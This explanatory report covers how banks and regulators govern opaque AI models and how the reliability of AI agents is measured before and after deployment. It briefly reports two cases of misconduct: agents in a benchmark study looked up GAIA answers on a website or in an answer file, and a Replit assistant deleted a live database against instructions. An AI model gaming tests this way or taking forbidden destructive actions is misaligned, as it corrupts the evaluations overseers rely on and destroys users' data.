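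*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. *Effective challenge* means that objective experts criticise the model and can get it changed. Under the guidance, these experts need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation. Standing matters when, for example, a validator finds that the model is too generous to people who recently became self-employed, but correcting it would lose the lending department a tenth of its new business. The finding is of little use unless the validator can overrule that department.

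A black-box model can pass outcomes analysis as easily as an interpretable one, because the test only compares outputs with actual events. Explanations matter for conceptual soundness and effective challenge, since an expert can hardly criticise reasoning that nobody can describe. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that other parts of the guidelines they reviewed also implicitly require explanations, although few mention explainability by name. For example, boards have to understand models well enough to question them, and SR 11-7 expected the staff who used a model to question its assumptions when the outputs made no sense.

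### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote still allows them to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its loan model therefore cannot object on that ground alone. The examiner would have to argue that the omission made the bank unsafe, which is hard to do before the model has lost money.

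SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but banks had reason to treat it as more than that. According to an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule.

For opaque models, the most important change is how a bank can show conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better. Interpretability measures presumably include post hoc methods such as SHAP. The guidance doesn't specify a method or a standard of faithfulness, so a bank can choose its own method and reference case, and both choices can change the reasons it finds for a model's output.

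Benchmarking compares a model's decisions with those of another model instead of explaining them. Suppose the bank runs a readable scorecard alongside its neural network on 10,000 applications, and their decisions differ on 300. Validators can review those 300 files and judge which model was right. This helps them find the network's oddities, but it reveals little about the other 9,700 applications. For example, if the credit bureau has started to count missed payments over five years instead of one, both models will overestimate risk and their decisions will match.

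The agencies also withdrew older documents that dealt with explanation more directly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet required a bank to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its intended use. Examiners were supposed to check whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. The nearest equivalent in SR 26-2 is the clause about interpretability measures.

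The new guidance is also narrower. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They also don't count simple arithmetic or fixed rules as models if there is no statistical or economic theory behind them. The guidance therefore excludes the rule-following payment agent that the OCC uses as an example of high risk, both because it is an agent and because it is a set of rules.

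One reason to exclude language models was that a validator can't compare a chatbot's answer with a later loan default. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, had also told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity created barriers. The American Banker article also says that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models slowed thoughtful deployment, but it criticizes removing a framework without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems. In April the agencies announced plans for a public request for information, "in the near future", about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

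### What examiners ask about language models and agents

By mid-2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already discussing AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report that Tolomia (2026) summarises. They pressed banks about AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, mainly to gather facts, and did not prescribe particular practices.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework has sixteen components and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably do so anyway, because it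 shows what examiners may look for.

A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), shows how the framework treats documentation, testing and explanation:

- Before a system goes into use, and after any material change, a bank may document what the system is for and what it is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For a customer assistant, the document might state that it can look up a balance but not change an address.
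- How much a bank tests, how often, and how independent the testers are may depend on how much the use matters. Validation may also need to allow for outputs that vary from run to run and for models that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- Explainability is one of several factors in a system's risk rating, along with the consequences of a decision and how easily the bank can reverse it.

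None of the sixteen components is devoted to explanation. A system that nobody can explain does not fail a test under this approach, but it may get a higher risk rating, and the bank may respond with tighter limits or more human review. That is sensible for an agent that sorts internal mail, but it leaves open what should happen when an unexplained system helps decide who gets a loan.

State authorities supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, most of them small and well below the $30 billion mark. In September 2026 their umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Unlike SR 26-2, it covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). The playbook is a guide to examinations, but it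 also affects banks' paperwork. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling firms how they expected them to document its use.

Supervisors may first ask a bank where it uses AI. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026), a bank that answers "nowhere" could still have to produce lists of its software, suppliers and approved tools, and records of recent changes to its platforms. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or staff may be using chatbots without permission. These records don't show how any model works, but they can help the bank find models it didn't know it had, which it must do before it can validate them.

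Examiners' power to act on firms' answers is disputed. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

### The argument for waivers

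The American agencies have lowered their demands for every bank. Seven months before SR 26-2, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute to keep an explainability standard and allow limited exceptions.

They first argue that deep neural networks will fail under the existing rules if supervisors strictly require a bank to explain how a model reached each result, because nobody can conclusively attribute a network's outputs to combinations of inputs. They add that models that are hard to explain tend to get high risk ratings, which bring even stricter requirements for explanation.

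Refusing such models has a drawback if they really are better, as in an example Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite from Dutch authorities. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements must use models whose results are "plausible and intuitive", but an AI model can produce a counterintuitive estimate of credit risk that later proves more accurate than the traditional one. A ban would deprive the bank of the better estimate and might deprive its customers of better service.

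The paper therefore proposes that developers first justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in varied scenarios with substantially different inputs. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it despite a limited shortfall against the explainability standard, taking into account how risky the use is.

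Safeguards would make up for the missing explanation. The bank, and sometimes outsiders, would often test whether the model gives consistent results. People would oversee it, and the bank would manage its data more strictly. Automated circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations. If the model could seriously harm customers or the bank itself, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appeared.

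Models that set a bank's capital requirement need an additional safeguard. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little of it. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, warned in 2001 that there could be no confidence in the estimates of a "black box" that staff did not understand well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models for only some kinds of loan, or setting a stricter *output floor*, which is a minimum for the capital requirement that a model produces.

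Suppose a bank has €100 million of consumer loans and nothing else. Under the standard method, the loans count at 75 per cent of their value, and the bank must hold capital of 8 per cent of that amount, or €6 million. Under the bank's own model, they count at 40 per cent, which would require only €3.2 million. The current international floor prevents the counted amount from falling below 72.5 per cent of the standard one, so the bank needs €4.35 million. If the supervisor raised the floor to 85 per cent for black-box models, the bank would need €5.1 million. A higher floor limits the damage from an error nobody can see, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. It also removes nearly half of what the bank saves by using its own model, and with it some of the incentive to build a better one.

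### The case against waivers

One objection is that few models would justify a waiver. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt whether complex models always predict better. In the TabArena comparison, CatBoost, a black box, had a typical error roughly 7 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine, which is readable. The proposal gives no figure for how much better a model has to be. A bank would probably consider 7 per cent significant, while a cautious supervisor might accept the larger error to get a model that validators can read.

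The evidence of better performance may also be misleading in just the cases where an explanation would help. The pneumonia model would have scored better on a performance test for rating asthma patients as less at risk, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied those patients the fast treatment that lowered their risk. Testing with substantially different inputs might reveal such a problem, but somebody has to think of the right test, which is easier for a person who can read the model.

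The safeguards also do not replace what the explanation would have provided. A model that always marks down applicants from one postcode will pass every consistency test. Circuit breakers react to sudden changes, such as refusals doubling in a day, but defaults take months or years to appear. Human oversight is weakest under the conditions for a waiver. A waiver requires the model to be clearly better than its rivals, and the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that people add least when the AI outperforms them.

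A bank supervisor also can't waive the laws on what lenders must tell refused applicants, so a bank with a waiver for its loan model would still need faithful explanations of individual refusals.

These objections are stronger for lending than for fraud detection. In fraud detection, a bank often learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, and it can release one that it blocked by mistake. It can therefore show that a complex model is better and notice quickly if that stops being true. In lending, results arrive slowly, and the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A waiver seems defensible for fraud detection but hard to justify for loan decisions.

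### How other sectors handle explanation

Insurance supervisors lean more towards simple models. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) advised supervisors in July 2025 to require meaningful explanations of outcomes from insurers, especially where an AI system has a material effect on customers or on the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones, or could deploy them with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it could consider a simpler model. If a highly complex system can't be explained well enough, the insurer should consider adding guardrails and human oversight and documenting them, which comes close to waiving the requirement to explain. In the United States, the draft *Artificial Intelligence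 Systems Evaluations* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) offers state regulators optional forms for examining insurers' AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply controls, including explainability, in proportion. Under Singapore's older principles for AI in finance, firms should also give customers a way to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal them and request a review.

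Aviation separates explanations by audience more clearly than banking does. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work in a team with them, and level 3 systems act with much more autonomy. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need explanations that help them examine a system before and after flights. Pilots and air traffic controllers need *operational* explanations, which have to arrive at the right moment and contain no more detail than the person can use in the time available, which may be only seconds when a pilot has to avoid another aircraft.

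For medical software, an explanation can determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. The FDA has authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology, usually because they are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale. It generally does not require that anyone be able to interpret the underlying network. The FDA therefore often accepts evidence of performance in place of an explanation, but a radiologist can compare the software's finding with the scan, while a loan officer has nothing similar to check against.

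### When a bank buys a model it cannot inspect

The loan applicant's bank bought its scoring model, and the seller may refuse to show how it works. SR 26-2 recognises that a bank may not receive a purchased model's code, data or methodology, but its principles still apply to that model. The bank should understand the model's design and performance, have someone validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

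Supervisors disagree about what to do when this understanding is incomplete. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under SR 11-7, banks could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for such models, and that Japan accepts validation with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest and considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Applied literally, that standard would rule out almost all language models, since even their developers understand them only partly.

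To run a sensitivity analysis, the bank needs only permission from the seller to send test cases. It could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except for the postcode, and see how often the score changes. If the scoring model had five inputs and the bank tried ten values of each, 100,000 queries would cover every combination. With twenty inputs there would be 10²⁰ combinations, so the bank could test only the patterns it already suspected.

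The bank can also check whether the seller has changed the model without telling it, for example by scoring the same 500 test applications every week. A scoring model that hasn't changed will return the same scores each time. A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the bank would have to compare the pattern of many answers before and after a suspected change.

A single bank has little power to demand more from a large technology company. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the concentration of cloud and AI services in a few such companies strengthens the case for supervising them directly. Some jurisdictions have begun to do so, but most still leave each financial firm to manage the risks from its suppliers.

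The EU's AI Act takes another route and puts duties on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring. Four of its articles bear directly on explanation:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, and the results of testing.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened.
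- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system is, when it may fail, and how to interpret its output. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can provide to help explain that output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

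Article 13 would help the bank most, because the bank would no longer have to negotiate for this information. However, the article does not entitle the bank to the code or the weights, and it sets no test of whether a system's explanations are faithful. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, so they may see more of the model than the bank that uses it. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, the four articles will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and then only to new or significantly redesigned models. Until then, a European bank, like an American one, has to rely on its contract and its own tests to learn how its scoring model works.

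## How is reliability tested before a system is released?

A bank that can't inspect the system it buys can still test it before customers depend on it. Such a test usually produces an accuracy figure, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the bank has a customer-service agent attempt three tasks five times each. The agent changes an address correctly all five times, disputes a charge correctly four times, and fails all five times to close a joint account. It succeeds in 9 of 15 attempts, so its accuracy is 60 per cent.

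The bank could also report pass@5, the share of tasks the agent completed at least once in five attempts, and pass^5, the share it completed every time. In the same trial, the agent completed two of the three tasks at least once and only one every time, so pass@5 is 2/3 and pass^5 is 1/3. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the version that works, but pass^5 matters more to a bank because a customer who disputes a charge gets one attempt.

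A second agent could also reach 60 per cent by succeeding three times out of five at every task. Its pass@5 would be 1 and its pass^5 would be 0. The bank could release the original agent and send joint accounts to staff, but this wouldn't work for the second agent, which might fail on any customer's request.

Even an accurate agent may not succeed every time it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task will complete only 59 per cent of tasks (0.9⁵) five times out of five. The data company Toloka tested 18 models on routine office work, and the highest share of tasks completed in all five attempts (pass^5) was 52 per cent, by GPT-5.5 (*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*).

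### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the four parts of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The final version of their study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. An earlier version, with 14 models, drew on more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University.

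The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and doing calculations. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The agent changes bookings and issues refunds while software plays the customer. The researchers planned for each agent to attempt each task five times under the same conditions, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and faulty tools. Where possible, they set the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly they pick words, to zero. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

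Errors in the tests can distort such results. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8 per cent on the full set and 71.8 per cent on those 26 tasks, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* (2024) found that such mistakes are widespread and also conceal real failures.

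Agents can also find the answers instead of working them out. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes many cases of agents going straight to a website that hosts GAIA's answers. Agents also had access to a folder containing a file with the correct answer. The researchers removed access to both for the final version.

### Consistency

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed. A task's score is

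1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

The bank's three tasks score 1, 0.36 and 1, for an average of 0.79. The task that always fails scores 1 because its result never changes.

An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave every task with mixed results an outcome-consistency score of 0. For five attempts, the formula estimated the variance as 5/4 times *p*(1 − *p*), then divided it by *p*(1 − *p*) instead of 0.25. Every mixed task therefore got 1 − 5/4, a negative number that the software replaced with 0, so four successes out of five scored the same as two. The researchers corrected the formula after readers pointed out the mistake, so outcome-consistency figures from the early version are out of date.

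An agent can still get a high corrected score by failing consistently. If it improves from no successes in five attempts to two, its score falls from 1 to 0.04. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents got 12.9 per cent of tasks right but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, level with the best, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. Deployers would therefore benefit from checking pass^5 too.

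Three more measurements concern how the agent works:

- *Distributional trajectory consistency* compares how often each type of action occurs in different attempts.
- *Sequential trajectory consistency* compares the order of the actions. If one attempt looks up a booking, checks the policy and pays a refund, and another checks the policy first, the actions are the same but two of the three positions differ. The score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.
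- *Resource consistency* compares costs such as time and money. It is exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average ratio of a cost's standard deviation to its mean. If costs typically vary by half their mean, the score is 0.61.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent in their outcomes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

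### Robustness

To measure robustness, the researchers divided an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9. They tested three kinds of change. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In the second, other software changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". In the third, software made tools fail with timeouts and server errors.

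Most agents coped almost perfectly with new formats and failing tools, but rewording the task hurt some of them badly, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than rewording. The design of the fault test may partly explain this. According to the published pseudocode, the test software triggers a fault in 20 per cent of tool calls, then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success on successive attempts. The agent would therefore meet a fault in only 2.1 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

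The rewording has flaws too. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. And because the score compares averages, an agent that fails the same number of tasks after the rewording, but different ones, still gets a perfect 1.

### Predictability and calibration

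After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence *c* with its success rate *y*:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of answers in the group) × |*y* − *c*|

Suppose an agent states 90 per cent confidence on 60 tasks and gets 45 of them right (75 per cent), and states 60 per cent confidence on 40 tasks and gets 22 right (55 per cent). Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.89.

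Good calibration doesn't necessarily help the bank decide which answers to check. An agent that always states 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Discrimination* measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the study's version, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that always states 70 per cent scores 0.79. An equally accurate agent that states 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong scores 0.97.

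Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination had not improved noticeably on GAIA, while on τ-bench it was generally better in newer models but often still poor. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 for discrimination on τ-bench, so a bank that sent staff the cases the model was least confident about would do little better than picking cases at random. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, so its confidence would be of some use in choosing cases.

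The researchers had agents rate their own confidence because people who use commercial models usually can't examine the models' internal workings. These ratings can be useful if they track success, which testers can check, even though language models often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached an answer. A more serious problem is that a differently worded prompt might produce different ratings. The study's prompt told agents to consider, among other things, whether they had met any errors.

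### Why safety stays out of the average

The last two measurements are *compliance*, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, and *harm severity*, which is 1 minus the average seriousness of the violations. The rules for τ-bench include verifying the customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. GPT-4o reads the record of each task, decides whether the agent broke a rule, and rates the seriousness of any errors. The study then gives each violating task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst error. The overall safety score is

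1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, which seems high for an agent that breaks rules this often. The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, which gives GPT-5.5 0.89. Including safety would raise that average to 0.90, despite the violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can conceal rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate problem.

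The researchers found that the newest models broke fewer rules, and that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. But these results depend on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judging much newer ones. The researchers acknowledge this and leave checks against human judgement to future work. Their severity scale is also lenient. GPT-4o's instructions describe exposing personal data as high severity, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the researchers count those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

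### Has reliability improved more slowly than accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. These are some of the dashboard's figures, including those from Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
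| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

Princeton University reports that accuracy on the GAIA benchmark rose by 24 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while reliability rose by 0.04. It also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

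The comparison is weaker than it looks, because reliability scores vary much less than accuracy scores. Averaged over both sets of tasks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even a poor agent gets a high reliability score, because almost all agents do well on robustness, and an agent that fails consistently still counts as consistent. The reliability score also partly measures accuracy. For example, an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The individual measurements are better evidence, and they show clear improvement in calibration but little in consistency or in agents' ability to identify their own mistakes.

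The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, so an accuracy near 80 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is equivalent to less than one task. The paper describes five attempts per task, but the published accuracies suggest three, because 79.5 per cent is 62 successes out of 78, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that figure. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set of tasks.

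### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, provides a guarantee about new cases, while measured calibration describes only past ones. The system gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one, and the list contains the right answer at least as often as the tester requires.

Suppose a program sorts customers' complaints into categories and the bank wants its lists to be right at least 80 per cent of the time:

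1. The bank takes nine complaints that the program has not seen and whose correct categories it knows.
2. For each complaint, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct category. In order, the results are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. It multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth number, 0.60, as its limit.
4. For each new complaint, the program lists every category whose probability is at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

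If the program gives a new complaint probabilities of 0.48 for fees, 0.42 for cards and 0.10 for fraud, the list contains fees and cards, and a person chooses between them. If it gives fees a probability of 0.90, the list contains only fees.

The guarantee assumes that the new complaint comes from the same source as the other nine. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being among the lowest eight, and therefore within the limit. This is true even if the program is bad, though a bad program will produce longer lists.

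The guarantee is an average over all complaints. If one complaint in twenty concerns fraud, the program could leave fraud off the list every time it was the right answer and still include the right answer for 80 per cent of all complaints. The method suits systems that choose from a fixed set of options, and is harder to apply to an agent that writes free text or takes hundreds of steps.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose the bank launches a new kind of card, and half of the next month's complaints have numbers above 0.60. The lists will contain the right category only half the time, but the software will still label them 80 per cent reliable. Calibration has the same weakness. A loan model whose estimates matched defaults in good years may be far too optimistic in a recession. The bank can discover such failures only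 from outcomes in actual use.

### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Suppose the bank wants to show that an agent gets fewer than 1 per cent of address changes wrong. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. After 299 trials without a failure, the bank can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. A good approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate:

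| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

If one trial fails, the bank needs 473 trials in total to support the same 1 per cent claim. It has to start again if it corrects the agent after the failure or if the supplier updates the model, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble actual use. Running the same address change 299 times would reveal little about other addresses. Similarly, completing all 26 τ-bench tasks would only rule out a failure rate above about 11 per cent on tasks of that kind, however many times the agent repeated each one.

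A representative trial is hard to define for agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that traditional reliability engineering requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they consider all three poorly defined for agents. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, receive almost any request, and depend on websites and tools that keep changing.

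### Rare and severe failures

The acceptable failure rate depends on what happens when the system fails. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. For the worst failures, the required rate may be too low for any test to confirm. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft.

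Aviation engineers analyse how each part could fail and test it under extreme conditions. Nobody can yet list a language model's possible failures in the same detail. Mathematical certificates of robustness don't require trials, but they cover only small changes to an input.

Suppose an agent handles a million requests a month and makes a severe mistake in one of every 100,000. It will make about ten such mistakes a month, but a test of 1,000 typical requests has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing one. Testers can improve their chances by choosing requests that seem likely to cause severe mistakes. However, the results then don't show how often the agent would fail in normal use, and the testers may not think of the requests that make it fail.

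Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measurements could have given early warning of several real incidents, including one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They didn't test that assistant. A few dozen test runs might have revealed a tendency to ignore such instructions, but they would almost certainly have missed a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

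A deployer can reduce the damage from such failures without knowing how often they occur. It can deny the system permission to delete records, or require a person to approve each deletion. An agent that issues refunds needs access to money, but the bank can cap each refund at €50. Ten wrong refunds a month would then cost at most €500.

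## How is reliability assessed once a system is in use?

No set of tests fully covers what people will ask of a system or the cases it will receive, so an organisation can assess it in stages. It can run the system in the background alongside its existing process, check it at each new site, let it act under review, and then compare what happens to people with and without it. The later stages give better evidence of the system's real effects, but more people suffer if it works badly.

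### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions cannot see its output. *The silent trial* describes such a trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC, the usual measure of how well such a model separates patients with the condition from those without it, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

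The developers found that the infants' ages and the share of obstructions on each side of the body had changed, and that the hospital had switched image formats. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. No doctor had acted on the worthless scores in the meantime.

Hiding the output from doctors also keeps it from influencing the outcomes used to assess the system. When doctors act on a warning, they may prevent the event it predicted, making a correct prediction look like a false alarm. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that also ran in shadow mode to rule out automation bias and delays to care. The results helped the hospital choose the system's settings and write its safety case.

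A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output, so it can't show whether patients will do better. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model performs under new conditions, but still calls for randomised trials to measure its effect on patients. There is also no standard way to run a silent trial, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review.

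Running a new system alongside the existing process, without acting on its output, works better for scoring models than for agents. A bank could score every applicant with a new model while its officers lend as before, and would later learn whether borrowers the model would have rejected repaid their loans. An agent that only proposes its first action never receives the results of that action, so the bank learns little about the steps that would have followed.

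### Validation at a new site

A model that works in one hospital may fail in another that has different patients, equipment or record-keeping. External validation tests the model on data from a site that was not involved in developing it.

The best-known example is a model from Epic, a company that supplies electronic health records to US hospitals. The model scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, 1,000 stays would produce about 181 alerts, 22 of them for patients with sepsis. Another 44 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

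Later studies found the same problem outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

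Some of that range depends on which predictions the researchers counted. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, and its inputs include signs that doctors are already worried. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2024) got the figure of 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. The model failed this test, which seems the fairer one because a hospital wants warnings its doctors don't already have.

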